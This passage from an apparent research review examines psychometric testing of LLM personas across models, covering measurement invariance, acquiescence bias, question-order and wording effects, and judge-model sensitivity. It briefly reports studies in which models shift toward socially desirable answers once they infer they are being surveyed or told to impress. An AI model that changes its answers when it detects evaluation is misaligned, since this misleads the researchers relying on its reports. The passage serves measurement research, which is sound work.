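Sühr's team suggested that the disagreement might arise because longer questionnaires tend to be more reliable, or because PaLM is better at imitating human variety. But both teams tested Llama 2 70B Chat, and their results for it don't conflict. Serapio-García and colleagues rated its reliability excellent and found a correlation of .82 between the two questionnaires. Sühr's team also found a high alpha, but a CFI of .29. Items that mix several traits can still produce a high alpha and a strong correlation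 between total scores. For this model, matching scales correlated more strongly than non-matching ones by .39, just short of the .40 that Serapio-García and colleagues required.

The researchers chose not to rely on factor analysis because the 1,250 prompts reused the same 50 self-descriptions and so did not represent 1,250 independent people, but they ran one as an extra check, to be read with caution. In GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, more than 72% of the items belonged to the same factor as in people. In Llama 2 7B Chat and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fewer than 45% did. The ordinary extraversion score correlated with the extraversion factor at .84 in Flan-PaLM 540B but only .19 in Llama 2 70B Chat, which suggests that the same score may mean different things on those two models.

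Their design can show that a score is useful for ranking prompts within one model, but not that a 4 on one model means the same as a 4 on another. Sühr's design can show that the test items don't group as they do in people. However, two models could differ from people in exactly the same way, and a persona's scores would then still be comparable between them.

The position paper by Sühr and colleagues argues more broadly against using human tests. A heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. They also consider human-looking averages weak evidence, because people's averages on these questionnaires lie near the middle of the scale, and so does the score of a respondent who chooses the same option for every item, once the tester has reversed the scores for the reverse-worded ones. They want researchers to build tests for AI systems from scratch.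 That advice suits persona testers, who don't need a persona to resemble a human being, but a new test would still have to pass the same invariance check between underlying models.

Comparing each model with people can't replace comparing the models with each other. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) compares the loadings of synthetic respondents on two small models with human loadings, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of loadings, where 1 means an identical pattern. For extraversion, the cosine averages .84 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and .94 for Llama-3-8B. Two models with these scores could match each other at anything from about .60 to .97.

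### How far the same persona text moves different models

Serapio-García and colleagues also wrote prompts that asked for each trait at nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Between the lowest and highest prompts, average scores on a five-point scale changed by 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct, out of a possible 4. The prompts' effect on scores therefore depended heavily on the model, though unequal loadings may account for part of the difference.

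Two studies from late 2026 give models much richer descriptions of real people. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) used the answers of 272 Taiwanese university students to seven questionnaires, on subjects including empathy, mood and loneliness. They gave 14 variants of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 one student's answers to one questionnaire, item by item, and had each model answer the other six as that student. They then compared the correlations between the questionnaires' 16 subscales in the models' answers with those in the students' answers.

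Larger models reproduced the pattern of human correlations better, but they also exaggerated it. The slope relating model correlations to human ones was 0.52 in Qwen 0.5B Instruct and 1.53 in Qwen 14B Instruct. If two human correlations differ by .20, the corresponding model correlations would differ by about .10 on the small model and .31 on the large one. Instruction tuning also raised the slope in Llama 8B, from 1.00 to 1.35. Part of the exaggeration arises because noise in the students' answers weakens the human correlations, but the models of 7B and above still had slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 after a correction for this noise.

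Hsu and colleagues also trained a simple statistical readout to predict the students' answers from the internal activity of nine of these models. The slopes from this readout varied much less, from 1.38 to 1.77. Small and large models may therefore hold similar information about a student and differ mainly in how much of it their answers reflect. But the readout itself inflates the slopes, so the evidence for this is only suggestive.

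In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from one respondent to the European Social Survey. A persona lists 31 attributes: country, nine facts such as age and health, and ratings of 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each persona, on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change. A linear regression on the attributes predicts 19% of the variance in the real people's answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

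Real people with the same profile still give different answers, while a model tends to give the answer typical of the profile. The persona's true influence on Gemini's answers is probably greater than 70%. Gemini ran at temperature 0, so nearly all the variation in its answers to a given question must come from the persona text, and the regression doesn't capture the effects of combinations of attributes.

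The persona accounts for a larger share of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers than in Gemini's, but it moves Gemini's answers further. GPT-5-mini's answers have 62% of the variance of human answers, and Gemini's have 87%. If the variance of human answers is set to 1, the persona accounts for 0.617 in Gemini, 0.468 in GPT-5-mini and 0.192 in people. Switching from Gemini to GPT-5-mini would shrink the typical difference between two personas by about an eighth.

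The models also rely on different lines of the same text. Personal values account for a little over half of the predictable variation in Gemini and about 70% in GPT-5-mini. Each model also shifts its answers by its own amount. Suchecki and Florès can't tell whether this shift is a difference in intercepts or a real difference in attitude, because they asked only one or two questions about most subjects.

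### Simulated men and women on one model

A tester can also test for invariance between groups of personas on a single model. In each study, Cipriani and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer questionnaires as about 300 simulated British people, described by age, gender and usually ethnicity. They tested invariance between the simulated men and women, and between the simulated sample and a sample of real people.

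On a 25-item scale of confidence with digital technology, the CFI for simulated men and women was .954 at the configural level, .953 at the metric level and .932 at the scalar level. The last drop, of .021, is twice the limit the researchers set. On a 15-item scale about noticing climate change, the factor model fitted poorly even before the researchers required equal intercepts, which lowered the CFI to .640. The abstract's claim of "full internal measurement invariance across gender" overstates the results for these two scales.

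Even a perfect result would not have applied to a different model. The simulated men and women all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any tendency of that model, such as choosing 4 whenever possible, would raise both groups' scores equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. Such a tendency can be detected only by having another model answer as the same people.

The comparison with real people adds a second kind of respondent but still involves only one language model. In this comparison, the technology scale reached configural invariance but not metric invariance, with a CFI drop of .016, and the climate scale failed at the configural level. Two new scales that Cipriani and colleagues developed on simulated data did reach scalar invariance with real samples.

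### The missing test between underlying models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether both loadings and intercepts are equal across underlying models, with persona specifications as the respondents. Several studies come close. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compares 50 models on 45 questionnaires, but its respondents are the models themselves.

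*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. Zhang and Ma gave personas made from real people's survey data to Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus, and varied how much detail each persona contained. Using a network method, they linked test items whose answers varied together and checked whether the links formed the same clusters in each group. On one Big Five inventory, the items formed the five expected clusters at every level of persona detail for Gemma, but at only one level for Qwen.

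Zhang and Ma found that the item clusters agreed better between models when the personas were richer. On another inventory, the clusters mixed items from different traits. Their analysis covers the grouping of items and the loadings, but not the intercepts, so it doesn't support comparing average scores.

By the usual guideline, the full test would need at least 300 different persona specifications. None of the models being tested should write them, since a model might follow a specification more easily if it wrote the text itself. The text should be relevant to the trait without repeating the questionnaire items. Zhang and Ma found that demographic facts alone predict personality answers poorly, and a persona that contains the items would only test copying.

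Each item should be given to the model several times, each time in a fresh conversation. Some items will probably have to be dropped, because an item whose answer never varies has no factor loading to compare. One of the models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested never changed its answers to two items across all 1,250 versions of the prompt. If answers cluster on two or three options, the analysis also needs a factor model designed for ordered categories.

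Because the same personas answer on both models, the tester should give each persona one row with both sets of answers, so that 20 items become 40 columns. The tester should also let the errors for the same item correlate across models, since an odd phrase in a persona could raise that item's score on both. The tester would then follow the usual invariance steps, using half the personas to find faulty items and the other half to confirm the result.

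The test needs no human sample, and cost is not much of an obstacle. Giving 60 items to 300 personas five times on each of two models would require 180,000 short answers, fewer than the 210,000 that Suchecki and Florès collected from each of their models.

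## Reverse-worded questions put to 56 models

Testers can tell a strong trait from a habit of choosing high numbers by including items worded in opposite directions. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is a forward item because agreeing with it raises the neuroticism score, and "I keep my cool" is a reverse item because agreeing with it lowers the score. An anxious respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent that favors high numbers agrees with both.

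A response bias is a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labeled option, regardless of what the question says. The best-known form is acquiescence, or agreeing with any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect in people. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) measured how much of the difference between models comes from response biases.

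Researchers gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Ten were proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, and 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models had no persona and answered each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe each answer with this equation:

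score = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + error

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. Averaging over many items makes the errors nearly cancel, which leaves:

- forward mean = trait + bias
- reverse mean = 2m − trait + bias

A stronger trait raises the forward mean and lowers the reverse mean, while a positive bias raises both. If a respondent averages 4.2 on the forward neuroticism items and 3.4 on the reverse ones, half the sum of the two means is 3.8. That is 0.8 above the midpoint of 3, so the estimated bias is +0.8. Half the difference is 0.4, and adding it to the midpoint gives an estimated trait of 3.4. Adding the bias to the trait gives the forward mean (3.4 + 0.8 = 4.2), and adding it to the reversed trait gives the reverse mean (6 − 3.4 + 0.8 = 3.4).

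The same equations show whether trait or bias accounts for more of the variation in a whole group. The test uses the covariance of the two means, which is positive if respondents with a high forward mean also tend to have a high reverse mean. The constant 2m drops out because it is the same for everyone:

Cov(forward, reverse) = Cov(trait + bias, −trait + bias)
= −Var(trait) + Cov(trait, bias) − Cov(bias, trait) + Var(bias)
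= Var(bias) − Var(trait)

The two middle terms cancel, so the covariance is negative when respondents differ more in the trait than in the bias, and positive when they differ more in the bias.

If trait and bias are also independent, each mean has a variance of Var(trait) + Var(bias). Dividing the covariance by that sum gives the correlation ρ, and the bias's share of the variance is (1 + ρ)/2. A correlation of −1 would mean that respondents differ only in the trait, and +1 that they differ only in the bias.

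### The results for models and people

The table gives the correlation between forward and reverse means for each trait. Five models gave the same answer to every item, so the middle column excludes them.

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
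| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

Every correlation is positive for the models and negative for people. For neuroticism, the models' correlation is .68, so bias accounts for (1 + .68)/2, or 84%, of the variation between models. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models and 9 to 16% of the variation between people.

These percentages describe differences between respondents, so even a small bias can account for a large share. If developers had trained all 56 models to have nearly the same character, the trait would hardly vary and a small bias would account for most of the differences. That may be part of the explanation, because the models' trait estimates did cluster near the middle of the scale. But the models' biases were also larger than people's.

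Larger open-weight models had slightly less bias. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −.14 to −.25, and none was statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation needs to be about .29 to reach significance, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit from size. Half the panel had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, so the headline percentages are also of limited use to an owner choosing between two leading models.

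The proprietary models had less bias than the open-weight ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion. However, an individual's figure includes some random error, and the proprietary models were consistently more biased than the average of all the people. Meyer and colleagues treat the proprietary results as descriptive because there were only ten such models.

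The cause of the bias is unknown. Some models leaned toward high numbers and others toward low ones, although training models to please users might be expected to make them agree too much.

### How the choice of items can manufacture a profile

The invented respondent with a trait of 3.4 scores 4.2 on the forward neuroticism items alone. On the reverse items alone, its raw answer of 3.4 is reversed to 6 − 3.4 = 2.6. A tester using only the forward items would report an anxious respondent, and a tester using only the reverse items would report a calm one. Their scores differ by 1.6, which is twice the bias.

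Meyer and colleagues compared forward-only and reverse-only profiles, and added risk questionnaires and gambling tasks. On average, the proprietary models were about two and a half times as biased as the average person, and the open-weight models were more than five times as biased. Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 also had substantially different profiles depending on which items the researchers used. The biases were larger on the risk measures than on the personality questionnaire.

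Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. If all the items are forward-worded, a model that tends to choose high numbers scores high on every one, so the items correlate across models as if they measured the same trait. Meyer and colleagues use the term response orthogonality for the proportion of items on which trait and bias push answers in opposite directions. Across 29 scales and tasks, that proportion correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items in the models' answers, but at only −.41 in people's. The models' Cronbach's alpha was .85 to .96 on scales with few or no reverse items. It fell below zero on balanced scales and reached −.52 on one task.

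The pattern held in all ten combinations of prompt format, answer extraction and option order that the researchers tried. Models sometimes misread negations, but leaving out reverse-worded items that contain a negation hardly changed the personality results.

Behavioral tasks also need this kind of balance. In a gambling task, the risky choice has to be option A in some problems and option B in others, or a model that always picks B will look like a risk-taker. The evidence from tasks is weaker, though, because in one of the main gambling tasks the risky option had one label in problems about gains and the other in problems about losses. A model that takes risks only to avoid losses could therefore appear to favor a label.

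### One persona on two models

Suppose a strict persona has a firmness of 4.0 on two models, and model A has a bias of +0.4 and model B a bias of −0.2. These invented figures give:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward mean | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Reverse mean | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Reverse mean after reversing the scores | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Average of forward and reversed scores | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The persona is equally firm on both models, which differ only in how they use the scale, but it looks firmer on A if the tester uses forward items and firmer on B if the tester uses reverse items. In the factor model, this bias is part of the intercept, so it violates scalar invariance. The invariance test can't detect it from forward items alone, but it can if reverse items are included, because their intercepts, after reverse-scoring, differ between the models in the opposite direction.

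With equal numbers of forward and reverse items, a constant bias cancels out of the total score, except near the ends of the scale. A persona with a firmness of 4.8 on a model with a bias of +0.8 would average 5.6 on the forward items, but the scale stops at 5. Its reverse mean is 2.0, which becomes 4.0 after reverse scoring, so the estimated trait is 4.5 instead of 4.8. This error affects very strict and very lenient personas most.

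The correlation test could also miss a bias when a tester runs many personas on one model. The personas differ widely in the trait, but a constant bias is the same for all of them, so the correlation would be strongly negative even if the bias were large. To find the bias, the tester has to compare the two models' average half-sums.

Meyer and colleagues tested models without personas, so their figures don't measure how much bias remains when a model plays a character. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a 68-item Lithuanian workplace survey as the same 100 real employees, each described by 11 facts such as age, position and sector. On average, the models agreed with items more than people did, by 0.24 human standard deviations. Models playing the same people still differed considerably in their tendency to agree. Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.54 standard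 deviations below the human level, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 1.26 above it.

The models also used a narrower range of the scale than the people did. The standard deviation of a respondent's answers was 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for the people. Meyer's equation has no term for this difference in range, and reverse-worded items don't correct it. A narrower range would bring the answers of strict and lenient personas closer together and could appear as a difference in loadings.

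How a tester collects the answers also matters. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), by the same researchers, tested GPT-6 Luna with these employee profiles through two interfaces, one that returns written answers and one that returns a probability for each point on the scale. The model's tendency to agree was 0.53 human standard deviations above the human level in its written answers and 1.48 above it through the probability interface. The prompts also differed, and the researchers couldn't confirm that both interfaces used the same weights. Even so, it would be unwise to measure a model's bias once, without a persona, and subtract that figure from every later score.

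Instead of writing reverse-worded items, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the answer labels on half the items, which takes less work. Nobody has tested this yet. Reversing the labels on all the items didn't help, because the bias still pushed every answer in the same direction.

### Reproducible profiles in Chinese and English

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about model profiles in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2, 157 items from seven questionnaires on subjects such as personality, moral values and social dominance. Each model answered every item five times in Chinese and five times in English. The researchers told each model to answer as itself, without role-play, and to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable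 meaning for an AI.

A classifier trained on four of the five rounds used the scored answers in the remaining round to identify the models correctly about 81 to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers trained on English answers were up to 78% accurate on Chinese ones, and up to 73% accurate in the other direction. The pattern of missing answers alone identified the model 67 to 78% of the time. After up to five attempts per item, 38% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers were still missing, compared with 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

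A stable bias could produce much of this result. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias keeps its direction and approximate size within a questionnaire, so it would reappear when the questionnaire is repeated, just as consistently as a trait would. The bias could also carry over between languages, since the numbered options stay the same. Shao and colleagues reversed the scores of reverse-worded items in the usual way but didn't estimate trait and bias separately.

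But a constant preference for high or low numbers can't account for all the differences. The models differed most on dominance and anti-egalitarianism, with Kimi K2 scoring highest on both. The social dominance questionnaire has equal numbers of forward and reverse items, so such a preference should cancel out, and too few answers were missing to upset the balance. At least some of the variation seems to depend on what the items say. Shao and colleagues have published their raw answers, so other researchers could test this by computing each model's half-sums and half-differences and trying to identify the models from each set alone.

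*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) offers stronger evidence that models differ in more than bias. Ten open-weight models rated over 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting, moral or masculine each word is. Kriegmair and Wulff divided the variation in the 74.9 million ratings into four parts: agreement among the models about a word, each model's overall bias, each model's own deviation on particular words, and noise. The word-specific deviations accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women.

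A model that only used a wider range of the scale would also show word-specific deviations, but in the same pattern as other models. Kriegmair and Wulff found that a model's deviations on one quality were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from another model's, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4. Because of these differences, two models in a persona test may have different intercepts on particular items even after the tester removes the overall bias. Kriegmair and Wulff acknowledge that whether the differences affect what models do in practice is an open question.

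### Socially desirable answers

A model may also give whichever answer makes a better impression. It would then agree that it respects others and disagree that it insults people, which raises its agreeableness score on both forward and reverse items. In Meyer's equation this effect counts as part of the trait, so reverse items can't correct for it.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes an experiment in which models inferred, after a handful of Big Five questions, that they were taking a personality survey. Their answers then became more socially desirable. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reworded 84 items on personality and values to make their purpose less obvious. The reworded questionnaires agreed better than the originals with profiles based on text the models had generated.

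Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, used personas to test a correction for socially desirable responding. They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and ran each on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each persona completed the questionnaire twice, once told to answer honestly and once told to make a really good impression. With ordinary rating scales, telling personas to make a good impression moved the scores in the desirable direction on all five traits in every model.

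Under the correction, the model reads two statements that are equally flattering or equally unflattering and marks on a seven-point scale which one describes the persona better. One flattering pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and one unflattering pair is "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the statements for desirability so that they could be matched. In a check on 100 adjectives, both models' ratings correlated at .95 with human ratings.

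The paired format greatly reduced the shift in most models, though some still shifted noticeably. It also recovered the intended profiles somewhat less well, but the correlation with the true profile usually stayed above .50. The size of this trade-off differed between models. Part of the loss may come from having less data, because 60 statements make 60 ratings but only 30 pairs.

The experiment measures how far a model's answers shift when it is told to impress, not how much it flatters a persona under honest instructions. A model that already gives every persona the most desirable answers has little room to shift and would look resistant. Okada and colleagues divide the average shift by how much it varies between personas, so a small but uniform shift can count as a large effect.

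Pairs can also introduce a different response bias, since a model may favor the statement on the left or the right. The scoring method pools all nine models to estimate how readily respondents choose each side, so it can't remove a preference peculiar to one model. A tester comparing two models should therefore present every pair in both orders.

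## The effect of question order and prompt wording in 25 models

A questionnaire with balanced items can still give different scores when a tester reorders or rewords the questions. If this changes a persona's score as much as switching models does, a tester who uses a single prompt can't tell whether a difference comes from the model or the prompt.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, measured these effects with their PERSIST test framework, collecting more than two million answers. They report 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters in the abstract, but list 27 open models plus Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 in the methods section and use 23 models in several of the main comparisons.

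The models rated 71 statements from 1 to 5, 44 on the Big Five and 27 on the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers presented the statements one at a time in a single conversation, so each model could see its earlier answers. They repeated the questionnaire in 250 random orders and calculated the standard deviation of each question's answers across those runs. In most experiments they set the temperature to 0, so differences between runs come mainly from the order.

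### What made the answers vary

Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 points. A standard deviation of 0.3 is modest for a single question. A model that answers 5 in 90% of the orders and 4 in the other 10% would have one. The effect on a trait score depends on whether the answers move together. The Big Five questionnaire has about nine items per trait, so the trait score's standard deviation falls to 0.1 (0.3 ÷ √9) if the answers vary independently, but stays at 0.3 if a new order shifts all nine the same way.

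Tosato and colleagues point out that some of the benefit of size may not be real. Larger models described themselves in more extreme and favorable terms, and an answer at the end of the scale can move in only one direction.

For the wording test, another model wrote 100 paraphrases of each question, and two of the researchers checked them. Paraphrasing significantly increased variability compared with reordering alone in the four models of 50 billion parameters or more, but not in the 19 smaller ones. The paper's chart of these changes runs from −0.2 to +0.2 points.

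Seeing earlier answers made the small models much less consistent and the large ones more consistent, so the abstract's warning that conversation history can increase variability applies to small models. The p-values for the large models are below .001 for history and below .01 for paraphrasing, but a signed-rank test on four models can't give a p-value below .125. The tests must have counted individual questions as observations, so they are weak evidence about large models in general.

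Answers also varied more when models reasoned in writing first. Variability rose with reasoning effort in OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, and it was higher in the reasoning versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude than in the versions without reasoning. The researchers ran this experiment at a temperature of 0.6, so the models chose words partly at random. A model that reasons writes far more text before answering, which gives these random choices more opportunities to change its answer. The increase may be mostly replication variation rather than greater sensitivity to question order.

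The researchers also compared the plain assistant with four personas. The Buddhist monk and the teacher gave steadier answers than the assistant. A persona with schizophrenia gave less steady ones, which might be expected from a model that accurately portrays disorganized thinking. According to the abstract, "misaligned personas" vary significantly more than the assistant, but the appendix to the extended version shows no significant difference for the antisocial persona (p = .26). For most of these comparisons, Tosato and colleagues report p-values without effect sizes, so it is hard to judge which differences would matter to an agent's owner.

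### Question order in simulated people

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compares the effect of question order with the variation between repeated runs. Gemini answered a 36-item questionnaire on media use as 1,141 Korean personas, three times in a fixed order and once in an order shuffled separately for each persona. Up to 14% of the personas changed their answer to a question between fixed-order runs, and up to 32% did when the order was shuffled.

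Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, used question order to study how GPT-4o distinguishes simulated Americans from simulated Chinese-Americans. Yuan compared the five trait scores from a 50-item Big Five questionnaire with the pattern of correlations among the answers within one completed questionnaire. Performance was probably measured as how accurately a classifier could tell the two groups apart. Randomizing the question order reduced performance by 21% for the trait scores. For the correlation patterns, performance fell by 42% when the questionnaires used different orders, but recovered to 84% when they shared an order, compared with 76% for the trait scores.

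If so, asking the questions in different orders can hide a difference between personas that is clear when the order is the same. A tester who compares two models should therefore use the same set of random orders for both. Yuan tested only GPT-4o, so the study doesn't show whether changing the order affects other models the same way.

### Separating the model from the wording

To separate the two effects, the tester has to run every wording on every model. The invented scores below are for the firmness of one strict persona, each averaged over many runs.

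| Wording | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.3 |

The persona is less firm on B with every wording. But a tester who used wording 2 on A and wording 1 on B would compare 3.4 with 3.6 and conclude that switching from A to B had made the persona firmer.

Using one wording on both models prevents this mistake, but the size of the gap still depends on which wording the tester picks. Each score is the sum of five parts:

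score = overall average + model effect + wording effect + interaction + run error

The overall average is 3.65. Model A adds 0.15 and wording 3 adds 0.20, so the predicted score for the two together is 4.0. The actual score is 4.1, and the remaining 0.1 is the interaction, meaning that wording 3 raises the score more on A than on B.

More runs don't remove the interaction. If W is the number of wordings and R the number of runs per wording on each model, then:

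variance of the estimated gap = G/W + 2E/(W × R)

G is the variance of the true gap across wordings, and E is the variance between runs. With one wording, the first term stays at G no matter how many runs the tester adds. In the table, G is about 0.027 if run error is negligible, so the standard error of the gap is 0.16 with one wording and 0.08 with four. The 90% confidence interval from the four wordings is about 0.11 to 0.49. The models therefore differ, but with an equivalence margin of 0.2 the tester can't tell whether the difference is large enough to matter.

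The wordings must all ask the same thing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument. For example, "Do you follow the refund policy?" and "Do you follow the refund policy when a customer is angry?" would be separate questions rather than two wordings of the same one.

How much the prompt matters relative to the model depends on what the tester measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of models' creative work, the choice of model for 41% and repeated runs for 11%. For fluency, the shares were 4%, 51% and 34%. The prompts used different strategies, such as assigning a persona or imposing a format, so rewording alone would probably account for less.

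### Changes of setting and life events

A prompt can also change the situation instead of the wording. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) told models that they were in one of six settings, such as a bar or a workplace, or had gone through one of six life events, such as marriage, divorce or losing a job. The models then completed a 60-item Big Five questionnaire with a maximum score of 60 per trait. The study tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b, and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, both running on GPT-4o-mini.

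A paraphrase should leave the answers unchanged, but a character who has just divorced has reason to answer differently. A tester swapping models needs to know whether both react alike. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, or almost one point per item. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14. Without a scenario, the neuroticism scores of Claude, Gemini and AutoGen were all between about 28 and 33. One sentence about a divorce can therefore change a score more than switching between those systems does, so a tester should check that an agent's stored memory mentions such an event for both models or for neither.

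The study doesn't establish which model is steadiest, because its text conflicts with one of its tables. In the text, Claude has larger swings after a divorce than GPT-4o-mini, but in the table, the average change is 0.07 for Claude, 1.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 6.27 for Gemini.

Results differed greatly between agent frameworks even with the same model, GPT-4o-mini. In new settings, conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points when the model ran alone, by roughly 4 to 6 in CAMEL and by nearly 20 in AutoGen. An agent's owner who changes the framework and the model at the same time could easily attribute the framework's effect to the model.

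Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini preset personalities. Its extraversion score averaged 52.5 with a high preset and 20.9 with a low one, a far bigger difference than any life event produced. The presets also reduced the reaction to a divorce. Extraversion fell by 3.3 points with the high preset and rose by 0.7 with the low one, compared with the fall of 10.3 without a preset. An explicit personality may therefore make a character less sensitive to its circumstances, though scores near the ends of the scale also have more room to move toward the middle. The researchers tested presets only on GPT-4o-mini, so it is unclear whether the same text would reduce another model's reactions as much.

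### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring artifact?

Concern about prompt format dates to at least 2023, when Sclar and colleagues reported accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent prompts (cited by Tosato and colleagues). Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They gave seven models six sets of test questions, each in 12 prompt templates.

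A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, without letting it write an answer. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to judged answers also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from .30 to .92.

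This is strong evidence that rigid scoring exaggerated the problem on such tests. But a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. When people checked a sample of the written answers, 27% of the questions had a different verdict under at least one of the 12 templates. Personality questions also have no correct answer for a judge to look for. Misread answers can't explain the PERSIST results either, because the models replied with a single digit and at most 0.35% of runs contained an invalid reply.

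Using a judge model adds another prompt whose wording can affect the results. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 judge models assess 880 items, each twice with one instruction and twice with a paraphrase. To separate the effect of wording from variation between identical runs, they subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the reduction exceeded their threshold for a meaningful effect. The largest reduction, about three times the next largest, occurred when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Judges often rate personas on the same kind of scale, so a tester should use identical judge instructions before and after a model swap, then repeat the comparison with other wordings.

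Recent models are still sensitive to prompts, but to different degrees. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typing errors and similar changes to words lowered it by 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively. Overall, a single type of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so some of these effects may be random variation between runs.

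*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides the best evidence for a middle position. Huang gave ten recent models 20 moral dilemmas in many equivalent forms, in 1.35 million trials. As with forward and reverse items, some forms asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it. When "yes" came first in the list of options, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 toward "no", on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The word "no" itself accounted for 0.70 of this, and its position in the list for 0.21.

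Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's pull by 0.70. This is compatible with the PERSIST result, since reasoning can weaken a consistent pull toward one word while making answers vary more between runs.

Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two judge models classify them. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the resulting positions had a median correlation of .87 with those from numerical ratings. The format strongly affected the answers of current models, as critics of single-prompt tests argue. But a more flexible method recovered a fairly stable judgment, as Hua and colleagues would expect. Huang used no persona specifications, and free-text answers may be less stable when a model is playing a character.

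## What models report about themselves and what 345,667 agent runs show

Questionnaires measure how a model answers questions, but an owner who switches models mostly wants to know how the agent will act. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for stable differences in how agents work, using existing records of 345,667 runs from 21 public benchmarks. In these benchmarks, agents fix software, browse the web, answer research questions or serve customers. Each record contains the agent's messages and tool calls, step by step.

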